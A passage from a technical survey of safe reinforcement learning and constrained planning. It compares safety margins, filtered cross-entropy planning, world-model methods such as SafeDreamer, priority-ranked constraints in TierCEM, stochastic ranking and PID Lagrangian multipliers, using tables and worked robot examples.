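| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 (filter only) | 1,588 | 198 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
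| No constraint | 2,331 | 344 | 78.7 | 40.3 | 202.1 | 194.3 |

The row for κ = 0 shows the effect of model error. The filter rejected plans with a predicted cost above the limit, yet the runner's actual cost was 30% over it. The runner exceeded the limit in as many rollouts as it did without a constraint, though by much less. Ma and colleagues treat this row as Liu and colleagues' method, but Ma and colleagues' formula uses the expected cost instead of the worst ensemble member's, so Liu and colleagues' original method may have done better.

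A margin of the right size fixes the problem. With κ = 10, the runner hardly moved. With κ = 1, it never broke the limit, but its reward was a quarter lower than with the adjusted margin. On Car-Racing, the adjusted margin still let the car skid in almost half of the training rollouts. The update can raise κ only after a violation, and with a limit of 0 it can never lower κ, because a rollout's cost is never negative.

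Ma and colleagues also compared CAP with three model-free methods, which they gave 1,000 rollouts each. PPO is a standard gradient method that ignores the cost, PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for it, and FOCOPS projects its updates back towards feasible policies.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Cost (limit 152) | Rollouts over | Car-Racing: reward | Cost (limit 0) | Rollouts over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
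| CAP | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 of 200 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,591 | 160 | 202.8 of 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |
| PPO | 2,791 | 297 | 378 of 1,000 | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 of 1,000 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP was safer by any measure at the end of training, with 2% of its rollouts over the limit, compared with 11% for PPO-Lagrangian and 20% for FOCOPS. On Car-Racing, CAP's advantage over FOCOPS came mostly from needing fewer rollouts, since 47% of its rollouts were over the limit, compared with 58% for FOCOPS. PPO-Lagrangian had a perfect final cost on Car-Racing because it learned to stand still.

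### Requiring safety in every plausible environment

A margin of adjustable size gives no guarantee once the designer has abandoned the formula behind it. Vignola and colleagues obtained one in 2026 for environments with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples possible environments instead of policies or plans. Each sample is a complete rule for how the robot moves in response to its actions, and a policy qualifies only if it is safe in all of them:

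cost of the policy in sampled environment m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

Among the policies that qualify, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward in the average model. It runs this policy for one rollout, uses the data to keep only the sampled environments that are still plausible, and chooses again.

If M is large enough, at least one sampled environment very likely lies within a small distance ζ of the true one everywhere. A policy that is safe in all the samples is safe in that one too, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference from the true environment. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost of at most d in the real environment. This guarantee holds jointly for all training rollouts, but it bounds expected cost, so a single rollout can still exceed d.

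The numbers in the theorem are demanding. The margin is

Δ = ζ × √k × T² × C / σ

where k is the number of state variables, T the length of a rollout, C the highest cost per step and σ the size of the random disturbances. For two state variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a sampled environment within about 0.000007 of the truth. If p is the chance that one sample comes this close, the algorithm needs about ln(1/δ)/p samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments. With δ = 0.05, that would be enough only if p were at least 9.5%, which is implausible at such precision. They describe the required number as a worst-case figure and find that far fewer samples work in practice.

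Before it starts, the algorithm must also know at least one policy that is safe, by some margin, in every environment the designer's prior knowledge allows. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe learning is otherwise ill-posed, because there would be no way to certify that the first policy is safe.

Starting from a safe policy also limits where the search can end. The algorithm tries safe policies that visit poorly understood situations and stops when no safe policy would add much information. It then returns a policy guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one it could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The guarantee does not cover better policies that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

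In simulation, Vignola and colleagues first used Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum with a limit on its speed and to swing up a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. Over five runs of each task, the algorithm stayed within the limit in every training rollout and came close to the best achievable reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the value of checking several environments.

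For more complex robots, they replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of five neural networks and started from recorded data. This version stayed within the limits on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, in 25 runs per task. They then tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres to reach a goal. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact. The car began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and learned over 75 further rollouts, in three runs. It improved on the earlier policy and stayed within the limit throughout. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

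This is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn safely on real hardware with such a method, though three runs on one task is a small test. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply here, because nothing ensures that at least one of the five networks is close to the truth. The experiments also do not test Wen and Topcu's filter. The Gaussian-process version searches with the cross-entropy method but ranks plans by reward minus fixed penalties, and the neural version trains a policy with an adjustable multiplier.

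The filter could easily include the safety requirement by counting a plan as feasible only if it meets the threshold in every sampled environment. Liu and colleagues' worst-member rule is similar, but it takes the worst prediction at each step rather than over the whole plan.

### Filtering plans from camera images

A robot with a camera needs a model that predicts the consequences of its actions from images. World models do this by compressing each image into a short list of numbers and predicting how the list changes. In 2023, Huang and colleagues added safety to DreamerV3, a leading world model, to create SafeDreamer, and tested three variants.

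| Variant | What picks the action | How the safe plans are ranked |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP | the filter, at every step | by reward |
| OSRP-Lag | the filter, at every step | by reward minus a multiplier times long-run cost |
| BSRP-Lag | a policy trained in the world model with a multiplier | no filter and no ranking |

The most quoted result is that BSRP-Lag, which does not filter plans, reduced cost by 94.3% compared with LAMBDA on five camera-based tasks, at a similar reward. LAMBDA is an older world-model method that also uses a multiplier, so this comparison does not measure the effect of filtering. Neither do SafeDreamer's results on Car-Racing, where BSRP-Lag had an average cost of 0.04, compared with 580 for DreamerV3 without a constraint.

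Huang and colleagues report that the three variants with a filter also did well, with costs close to zero on the camera tasks. OSRP got more reward than BSRP-Lag when the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict the obstacles' movements afresh at every step. BSRP-Lag did better at pushing a box. It learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly, which the planners rarely found with a limited number of short plans.

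The threshold in these experiments was 2 violations per rollout, although the aim was to have none. A learned cost model rarely outputs exactly 0, even in a safe state. With a threshold of 0, it might be that no plan ever passes, and the planner would then keep ranking plans by cost and never by reward. Huang and colleagues scale a plan's predicted cost up to the length of a whole rollout before comparing it with the threshold. For plans of 15 steps and rollouts of 1,000, a total of 2 corresponds to 0.03 per plan. A plan can therefore pass despite small errors in the cost model, but one with a single confidently predicted collision has a scaled cost of about 67 and fails.

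The filter depends on what the world model retains from the image. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct its input images, the cost of BSRP-Lag no longer fell. A larger internal state led to lower costs. A small obstacle adds little to the predicted reward, so without the reconstruction task, training does less to make the model keep track of it. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues obtained more encouraging results in October 2026 with a pretrained world model that they left unchanged. Added networks predicted how far each plan would stay from violating each constraint. When two constraints conflicted, their ranked filters still relaxed the intended one, as they had with exact measurements.

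### Hazards beyond the end of the plan

The filter can be unsafe even with a perfect model. Huang and colleagues also ran the constrained cross-entropy method with the actual simulator in place of a learned model, so that every prediction was correct. This planner still struggled to stay safe among dense or moving obstacles. They attribute this to its short horizon of 15 steps and the lack of any estimate of the cost after that.

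A heavy robot might move 10 cm per step and need 2 metres to stop. A 15-step plan covers at most 1.5 metres. When the robot is 1.6 metres from a wall, a plan to continue at full speed contains no collision and earns the most reward, so it passes the filter and ranks first, even though the robot can no longer avoid the wall. A few steps later, every plan contains a collision, and the filter can only choose the least bad one.

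Moving obstacles create the same problem even for a robot that can stop at once. A gap between two obstacles may stay open for the next 15 steps and then close, and standing still is not safe if an obstacle is approaching. The simulator-based planner also drew only 150 plans per iteration, compared with 500 for SafeDreamer, because simulation is slow, and this smaller sample may explain some of its failures.

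The usual remedy is a cost critic, a network that estimates the total future cost from a plan's final state. OSRP-Lag uses one only to rank plans. Its threshold test still counts only the predicted cost within the 15 steps, so the plan that dooms the heavy robot would pass, though its long-run cost would lower its ranking score. Huang and colleagues cap the multiplier at 0.1, so one unit of long-run cost can offset at most 0.1 units of reward. Even so, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP on a task with many obstacles.

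As a stricter remedy, *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) requires each plan to avoid the predicted obstacles and to end in a safe set, made up of states from which the robot has completed the task before. From any of these states, the robot can avoid a violation by repeating what worked before. *LS3* would reject the heavy robot's full-speed plan, since no successful run passed through a state 10 cm from the wall at full speed.

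Because the robot works from images, a network estimates whether a predicted state belongs to the safe set. Wilcox and colleagues train it on states from successful and unsuccessful runs. A state also gets partial credit if its successor is in the set, so one failed run does not rule out every state in it. The method needs demonstrations of success and examples of violations before it starts, and it suits tasks that the robot repeats with the same goal. In three simulated tasks and one with a real robot arm routing a cable, it learned more efficiently than earlier algorithms. The safe set grows as the robot succeeds from new states, but it is not an absolute barrier because the planner's cut-off for membership is adjustable.

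### When few plans are feasible

Longer plans would reveal more hazards, but fewer of them pass the filter. Suppose each random action has an 80% chance of keeping the robot safe, independently of the others. About 11% of 10-step plans are then free of violations, 1.2% of 20-step plans and 0.12% of 30-step plans. A batch of 500 would average about 54, 6 and 0.6 feasible plans, respectively. Ranking by cost helps later batches, but the first ones contain few feasible plans to select. Younger notes that, in general, rejection cannot guarantee a feasible plan with any finite number of samples, and that the chance of finding one falls with longer horizons and tighter constraints.

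Younger's planner, published in November 2026, uses the safety constraint to guide the search. It starts from a sampled plan and replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around that plan. It then solves directly for the best nearby plan, with the constraint imposed at every step. The planner tests the result in the full model, keeps it if it is better, and repeats. The method requires a model whose slope has no sudden jumps, so Younger builds the networks from smoothed components.

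The constraint also compensates for short planning horizons. A network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, minus a safety buffer, and each step may reduce this margin by at most 5%. A robot with a margin of 1 metre must still have at least 95 cm after one step and about 60 cm after ten, so it has to slow down as it approaches a wall, even if the collision would happen after the end of the plan.

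Younger compared this planner with two that only sample: the cross-entropy method and the related MPPI, which averages all plans, giving better ones more weight. The tests used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and models trained only on recorded data. Each rollout ended at its first violation. All planners had the same computing time per action, which let the sampling planners draw 128 times as many plans as this one.

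In the main comparison, Younger's planner had fewer violations than both, but the difference was not statistically significant, so sampling is still competitive on safety in these tasks. The newer planner earned more reward with plans of 10 steps, and significantly more with plans of 20 and 30. It was much less safe without a sampled plan to start from, because it can only improve a plan gradually and may get stuck near a bad one.

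The planner also reports whether its plan meets the constraints and cannot be improved by small changes, or whether it found no feasible plan nearby. A sampling planner does not report when it falls back on the least unsafe plan, but the designer can add this signal simply by counting the feasible plans in the last batch. Both signals are based on the learned model, so a plan reported as feasible could still take the robot over the stairwell edge that the model misplaced.

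## What strict filtering costs, and rules that relax it

A strict safety threshold reduces reward because the search has to reject higher-reward policies that exceed the limit. It also requires more samples because the search may have to draw many candidates to find feasible ones.

### The reward given up at a threshold

For each threshold d, the highest expected reward that a feasible policy can earn is:

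V(d) = max E[R] over all policies with E[C] ≤ d

A plot of V against d shows how much each tightening of the limit reduces the reward. The curve never falls as d rises, because a policy that is feasible at one threshold is also feasible at any looser one. It becomes flat once the limit is loose enough to admit the policy with the highest reward of all.

The robot near the stairwell can stand still (reward 0, cost 0), take the detour (reward 500, cost 0.5) or take the direct route (reward 600, cost 3). With only these options, the points on the curve are:

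| Threshold d | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward with one fixed option | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Best reward with a random choice before each rollout | 0 | 250 | 500 | 520 | 560 | 600 | 600 |

The first row rises in jumps, while the second rises steeply, then slowly, then not at all. At d = 1, the robot can take the direct route one time in five, for an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 and an expected reward of 520. That is 20 points more than a search over fixed routes can find. Few designers would want those points, though, because the robot earns them by using its full allowance of steps in the stairwell.

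The slope of the second row is the reward lost for each unit by which the cost limit is tightened. Tightening the limit from 3 to 0.5 lowers reward by 40 points per unit, and tightening it from 0.5 to 0 lowers it by 1,000 points per unit. The search with a fixed penalty changed its choice of route at these same two weights, 40 and 1,000. A designer who knew the curve would probably accept the first tightening and think hard about the second.

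Roldan Sanchez and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with TierCEM, their planner that applies constraints in order of priority. A simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target while avoiding a forbidden zone and staying inside a workspace, two constraints that could be satisfied together. They kept the thresholds fixed and varied how many of the final iterations, out of 30 in the search, used the filters. The earlier iterations ignored the constraints.

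| Iterations with filters (of 30) | Time in the forbidden zone | Time outside the workspace | Final distance from the target (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 41.0% | 14.8 |
| 10 | 11.7% | 39.7% | 15.2 |
| 20 | 10.3% | 33.5% | 17.7 |
| 25 | 9.2% | 27.1% | 18.6 |
| 30 | 9.6% | 20.9% | 26.7 |

The last increase in strictness added the most error. Going from 20 to 25 filtered iterations cut the time outside the workspace by 6.4 percentage points and added 0.9 pixels to the error. Going from 25 to 30 cut the time by a similar 6.2 points but added 8.1 pixels. The errors have standard deviations of 3 to 4 pixels, so the exact ratio between the two increases is uncertain. The constrained cross-entropy method performed almost the same as the fully filtered search, with 8.7%, 20.4% and 26.1 pixels. Even these searches often broke the constraints, probably because they relied on a learned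 model's predictions.

### The candidates a search has to draw

If a share p of the candidates is feasible, finding k feasible ones takes k/p draws on average. Liu and colleagues' planner uses 12 elites, so with p = 0.001, finding that many feasible candidates takes 12,000 draws on average. A 95% chance of finding 12 requires about 18,200 draws. A batch of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one feasible candidate.

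These figures apply to a search that only discards infeasible candidates. Ranking by cost can reduce them greatly, because the refit raises p from one batch to the next. In the best case, which a Gaussian refit rarely achieves, each refitted distribution produces candidates just like the previous elites. With 120 candidates and 12 elites per batch, the first elites are the safest 10% of the original distribution, the second the safest 1%, and the third the safest 0.1%, all of which are feasible. Three batches, or 360 draws, therefore yield 12 feasible candidates, which would take about 12,000 draws by discarding alone.

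Wen and Topcu point out that the candidates can run in parallel. With 1,000 simulators, 12,000 evaluations take as long as 12 in a row. The total computation stays the same, however, and a laboratory with one physical robot can't test candidates in parallel.

Each driving experiment in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* took about five hours using the constrained cross-entropy method with 50 rollouts in parallel, although the policies had only five parameters.

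### A better region behind an infeasible one

Strict filtering can also keep the search away from the best feasible policies. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and a reward of 5 + θ. It is feasible only if θ is between −1 and 1 or between 4 and 6. The best feasible policy is at θ = 6, with a reward of 11.

A search that starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 draws values above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. About 68% of its candidates lie in the left-hand region, so with ρ = 0.1 it ranks by reward from the start. The elites lie between about 0.65 and 1, and a full refit to them gives a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The right-hand region is now more than 30 standard deviations away, and the search will settle near θ = 1 with a reward of about 6.

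The ordinary cross-entropy method would cross the gap, because the reward rises all the way. The strict rule discards the candidates just above 1 that lead in the right direction. A wider starting distribution would help, as it did in the example with two cost valleys, but the designer would have to know in advance how wide to make it.

Crossing the gap requires running infeasible policies. This may be unacceptable on a real robot, and Vignola and colleagues' algorithm gives up regions beyond the gap to keep training safe. In a simulator, running infeasible policies harms nobody, so only the policy that the search returns has to meet the limit. The search can therefore use a softer ranking along the way and apply a strict test at the end.

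### Letting infeasible candidates compete

Evolutionary computation, which improves a population of solutions by selection and random variation, has dealt with this problem for decades. A standard starting point is a set of three rules that Kalyanmoy Deb proposed in 2000 for comparing two candidates:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher reward wins.
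- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Deb's rules, applied to a whole batch, select the same elites as Wen and Topcu's rule. If fewer than k candidates are feasible, Deb's rules select all the feasible ones and the least unsafe of the rest. These are the k candidates with the lowest costs, which Wen and Topcu's rule also selects. If at least k are feasible, both methods select the k feasible candidates with the highest rewards. The constrained cross-entropy method therefore shares the known weakness of Deb's rules, and the known remedies also apply to it.

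One remedy is stochastic ranking, which Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao introduced in 2000. The procedure goes through the list of candidates repeatedly, compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Two feasible neighbours always compete on reward. If at least one is infeasible, they compete on reward with probability P_f and otherwise on the size of the violation, usually the squared excess over the threshold:

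φ = max(0, E[C] − d)²

Setting P_f = 0 gives Deb's ranking, and setting P_f = 1 ranks by reward alone. At P_f = 0.45, an infeasible candidate with a high reward beats a feasible neighbour 45% of the time. It has to win several of these comparisons to get near the top, and the feasible candidates it overtook can move back ahead of it on the next pass. A few infeasible candidates still end up among the elites. In the example with the gap, these would be the ones just above θ = 1.

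Unlike with a weighted sum, doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, because only the order of the rewards matters. Someone still has to choose P_f, which can't be interpreted in units of harm. Stochastic ranking also doesn't guarantee that the final policy is feasible.

Another remedy is to treat a candidate as feasible if its cost is at most d + ε, and to lower the tolerance ε towards 0 during the search. If costs in the gap exceed the threshold by at most 2, a starting tolerance of 2 makes the whole stretch from −1 to 6 feasible, and the search can climb across the gap before it becomes infeasible again. If ε falls too fast, the search may still be in the gap when that happens, and ranking by cost may then take it back to the left-hand side.

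Diouane and colleagues use a similar-looking shrinking tolerance, but only to allow for errors in the estimated cost. Their search is not designed to cross a wide infeasible region.

### What softer rankings achieved in reinforcement learning

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) used stochastic ranking to train five simulated robots to walk or swim with an average torque of at most 0.4 per motor. The algorithm, ECRL, evolves a population of policies and uses the experience they collect to train another policy by gradients. The ranking determines which policies in the population survive unchanged, and adjustable multipliers penalise violations of the torque limit in the gradient training.

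ECRL met the limit on three of the five robots. Every other method also met it on one of these, the four-legged Ant, but only ECRL met it on the other two, Hopper and Swimmer. No method met the limit on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, though ECRL came closest. Fixed penalties were a poor alternative, since none of the eight weights that Hu and colleagues tried, from 0.00001 to 100, worked well for all five robots.

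It is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed. When Hu and colleagues removed the multipliers and kept the ranking, the method did well only on Ant, the easy case. They argue that the method needs both parts. Selecting the population on reward alone would give the gradient training mostly experience from unsafe policies, and applying the limit only in that selection would leave the gradient training unconstrained.

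A second algorithm from the same group uses stochastic ranking without multipliers. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to assign transport jobs to driverless vehicles on a factory floor. The policy had to finish all jobs as early as possible, with an average delay of at most 50. It received its reward and cost only after the last job, which makes it hard to identify good assignments with gradient methods.

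The algorithm, ACERL, draws 256 noisy copies of the current policy in each generation, ranks them, and moves the policy towards the higher-ranked ones. It met the delay limit in 100% of training cases and 97% of test cases, while RCPOM, a gradient method with a multiplier, met it in 60% and 63%. ACERL took about 30 minutes to train on a million steps, while the gradient methods took over an hour.

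Most of this advantage has little to do with stochastic ranking. Hu and colleagues also ran their algorithm with other ways of scoring candidates and other ways of choosing which training cases to practise on:

| How the algorithm scores candidates | Adaptive choice of cases: training | Test | Equal use of cases: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic ranking | 100% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
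| Weighted sum of reward and penalty | 95% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Rank by reward alone | 93% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Ranking by reward alone already met the limit in 93% of cases, perhaps because finishing early also keeps delays short. Stochastic ranking added 7 points in training and 4 in testing, but almost nothing when the algorithm used all training cases equally. The gap to RCPOM probably comes mainly from the evolutionary search, which needs only a final score. The 97% also depends on test cases that closely resemble the training cases. On more heavily altered cases, the share that met the limit ranged from 75% to 95%.

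Neither paper compares stochastic ranking with a strict feasible-first ranking. They show that a softer rule can work in reinforcement learning, but they provide no evidence that it works better than a strict one.

### When no plan satisfies every constraint

A task may also be impossible without violating a constraint. Softer rankings don't settle this case, because someone still has to decide which violation is acceptable. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues built TierCEM for such tasks. It ranks the constraints, which can include progress towards the goal, and gives each one a margin that is positive if the plan satisfies it.

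The filters work as follows on five invented plans for a robot in a marked lane with a forbidden zone across it.

| Plan | Progress | Margin to the forbidden zone | Margin to the edge of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight ahead | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| B: narrow detour | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| C: wide detour | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| D: stand still | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| E: back away | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

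If the constraints are ordered progress, zone, lane, the first filter keeps A, B and C, and the second keeps B and C. The third would remove both, so TierCEM keeps them and ranks them by how little they violate the lane constraint, which puts B first. If the order is progress, lane, zone, only A passes the lane filter, so the robot drives through the zone. If progress comes last, D and E pass the first two filters, and D ranks first because it loses no progress. The constrained cross-entropy method, which treats the spatial constraints as a single condition, would also rank D first.

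In the experiment, a simulated robot faced the same conflict in two dimensions and could stop at any time. Each iteration of a search sampled 1,200 eight-step plans. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran each method 20 times with the zone ranked above the lane and 20 times with the ranking reversed. The table shows totals over all 40 runs of each method.

| Method | Reached the goal (of 40 runs) | Broke the higher-priority constraint | Broke the lower-priority constraint |
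|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, progress first | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Constrained cross-entropy method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal penalty weights | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Hand-tuned penalty weights | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The hand-tuned weights did as well as TierCEM, but Roldan Sanchez and colleagues had to reverse them whenever they reversed the priorities. Only one of the nine pairs they tried, with a ratio of 25 to 1, protected the higher-priority constraint in all 40 runs. No equal weight solved the problem. At weights from 0.05 to 2, the robot crossed the zone every time, and at 5 it reached the goal in only 2 of 20 runs.

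TierCEM replaces the weights with an order, but it is also sensitive to its settings. When the starting variance was 0.75 instead of 1, the robot reached the goal in only 2 of 10 runs, and in none when TierCEM drew two or four times as many plans. When the lane was narrower and the zone had priority, the robot succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. One likely reason is that a filter applies as long as even one plan passes it, so the search can collapse onto that plan. The search can also collapse with Liu and colleagues' early switch to ranking by reward.

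Push-T, a task that involves pushing a block along a lane partly obstructed by a forbidden zone, shows both the drawback and the benefit of relaxing a constraint. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran it with the original target and with two that were farther away. TierCEM prioritized progress first, then avoiding the zone, then staying in the lane.

| | Original target | Farther | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
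| Final distance from target, constrained cross-entropy method (pixels) | 21 | 56 | 88 |
| Final distance from target, TierCEM (pixels) | 21 | 16 | 31 |
| Time outside the lane, constrained cross-entropy method | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Time outside the lane, TierCEM | 65% | 72% | 57% |

At the original target, the strict rule worked better than TierCEM. It got the block just as close and kept the robot in the lane almost all the time, whereas under TierCEM the robot was unnecessarily outside the lane for 65% of the steps. Relaxing the rule helped only when the target was farther away.

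In the version with a learned world model, the constrained cross-entropy method left the block 105 pixels from the target, with almost no violations. With the zone ranked above the lane, TierCEM got to 58 pixels and spent 10% of the steps in the zone and 66% outside the lane. With the order reversed, it got to 45 pixels and spent 54% of the steps in the zone and 3% outside the lane. Errors in the learned model don't fully explain the strict rule's result, because the search also had only 300 candidates per iteration instead of 1,200. Plans that complete the task and satisfy both constraints were rare, so a smaller batch was more likely to contain none.

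### When stopping is the right answer

Whether a robot that stops short of its goal has failed depends on what the threshold represents. If the forbidden zone is a stairwell and the only route leads through it, stopping is correct, just as a Seldonian algorithm is correct to return "No Solution Found" when no candidate passes the test. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues describe the constrained cross-entropy method's behaviour as consistent with its objective. If the constraint is only a preference, such as keeping to a marked lane, stopping permanently is a poor result, but the designer is at fault for making a preference a strict limit.

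A robot can also stop when a safe route exists. In one variant of the navigation task, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the forbidden zone partly out of the way. With progress as the first priority and the zone as the second, TierCEM reached the goal in all ten runs without breaking either spatial constraint. With progress last, it never reached the goal, perhaps because few random plans stay in the lane, avoid the zone and still advance. Errors in the measured cost can have the same effect. In another test, the robot could reach the goal safely using exact distances, but it stopped well short when the researchers added random noise to those distances.

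When a robot finds no safe route, an observer can't tell whether none exists or the search missed one. Before relaxing a limit, a designer should investigate by drawing more candidates, planning further ahead or checking the cost measure against the real environment.

Stopping is not always possible or safe, either. A car that stops on a motorway is a hazard, and the cost function should penalize that. In a test with a robot that had momentum, TierCEM could avoid the zone by leaving the lane as long as the robot's stopping distance was shorter than the gap in front of it. At higher speeds, the robot entered the zone even though avoiding it was the highest-priority constraint.

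Putting progress first is also risky because, if every plan that makes progress enters the forbidden zone, TierCEM chooses one of them over standing still, even if the progress is tiny. For a zone that the robot must never enter, the safer order is zone, progress, lane. This order also selects B from the five plans in the example, but if B and C were unavailable, the robot would stop instead of driving through the zone. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues' conflict experiments put progress either first or last, so they do not test this order.

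### Ranking several constraints without an order of priority

When the designer has not ranked the constraints by priority, the search still needs a way to compare candidates that break different ones. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* ranks candidates by the number of constraints they break, then by the total size of the violations, and only then by reward. Its simulated cars had to cross a junction under four limits. They could speed in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car in 20%, be off the road in 10% and be in a collision in 5%.

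Ranking policies first by how many constraints they break can produce odd results. A policy that collides in 30% of steps and meets the other limits breaks one constraint. A policy that is too fast in 21% of steps and too close in 21% breaks two, so it ranks lower, although almost anyone would consider it safer. The problem disappears once enough policies meet all four limits. Until then, the search can favour policies with one severe fault.

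Other rules avoid this mistake. Ranking by the worst single violation puts the second policy first, since its largest excess is 1 percentage point, compared with 25 for the first. Ranking by the sum of squared violations, as ECRL does for several constraints, gives the same order, since the sum is 0.0002 for the second policy and 0.0625 for the first. But both rules compare or add violations, which works for four shares of time because they have the same unit. If the violations are a distance in metres and a force in newtons, the designer has to choose a scale for each, which amounts to choosing weights again.

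## Comparison with Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method subtracts a cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the reward. During training, it raises λ while the policy's cost is over the limit and lowers λ while the cost is under it. The method is the main alternative to filtering candidates because it works with almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm, including the gradient methods that train large networks.

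### How the multiplier works

The method combines reward, cost and threshold in one function, the Lagrangian:

Lagrangian = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrangian method can be viewed as a game in which an opponent picks λ ≥ 0 to minimize E[R] − λ(E[C] − d). If the policy is infeasible, E[C] − d is positive, and the opponent can lower this value without limit by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves E[R]. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the feasible one with the highest expected reward, which solves the constrained problem.

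Training reverses the order and alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy for the current λ. Since λ × d does not depend on the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step, where r and c are the step's reward and cost. The second update changes λ. The gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is −(E[C] − d), and a step of size α against it gives:

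new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (E[C] − d))

λ rises while the limit is broken, falls while there is room to spare, and stays put only if the cost equals the threshold or λ has reached 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a learned price of constraint violation.

Suppose the robot near the stairwell starts with λ = 0, d = 1 and α = 5, and training finds the best route for each λ. It first finds the direct route (reward 600, cost 3), which raises λ by 10 per update. After four updates λ is 40, and the detour (reward 500, cost 0.5) scores as well as the direct route. Each update with the detour lowers λ by 2.5. Once λ is below 40, the direct route scores higher again, and one update with it raises λ by 10. From then on, λ cycles between 37.5 and 47.5, and the robot takes the detour in four rounds out of five.

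Over the cycle, the average cost is exactly 1 and the average reward is 520, the highest that randomizing between the routes can achieve at this threshold. But λ never converges, and in one round out of five the policy's cost is three times the limit.

### Overshoot and oscillation

Real training changes the policy only a little between updates of λ, so the cycle becomes a slow oscillation. Apart from the floor at 0, λ is the sum of all past violations times the step size, so it rises as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to it. The high λ then pushes the cost far below the limit, and λ falls only while the cost is below the limit.

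Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers know this update as integral control and have a standard remedy for its oscillations. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds a term for the current error and one for its rate of change:

λ = max(0, K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × (sum of past violations) + K_D × (rise in cost since the last update))

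The three constants K are gains that the designer sets. The sum cannot fall below 0, and the last term counts only increases in cost. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula is essentially the basic method.

A small model shows what the proportional term does. Suppose that at each update, reward learning raises the cost by 4 and the penalty lowers it by 4λ, so the cost stays constant when λ = 1. The cost limit is 20, K_I is 0.05, and K_P is either 0 or 0.1.

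| Update | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, integral term only | 20.0 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| λ, integral term only | 0 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 20.0 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| λ, with proportional term | 0 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

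With the integral term alone, λ is twice its proper value when the cost returns to the limit, and the cost oscillates indefinitely. The proportional term makes λ rise and fall sooner, so the cost settles after one modest overshoot.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments with the basic method. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and overshoot, for robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Raising K_I also damped the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes in response to noise and the robot received less reward. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot by reacting while the cost was still rising towards the limit.

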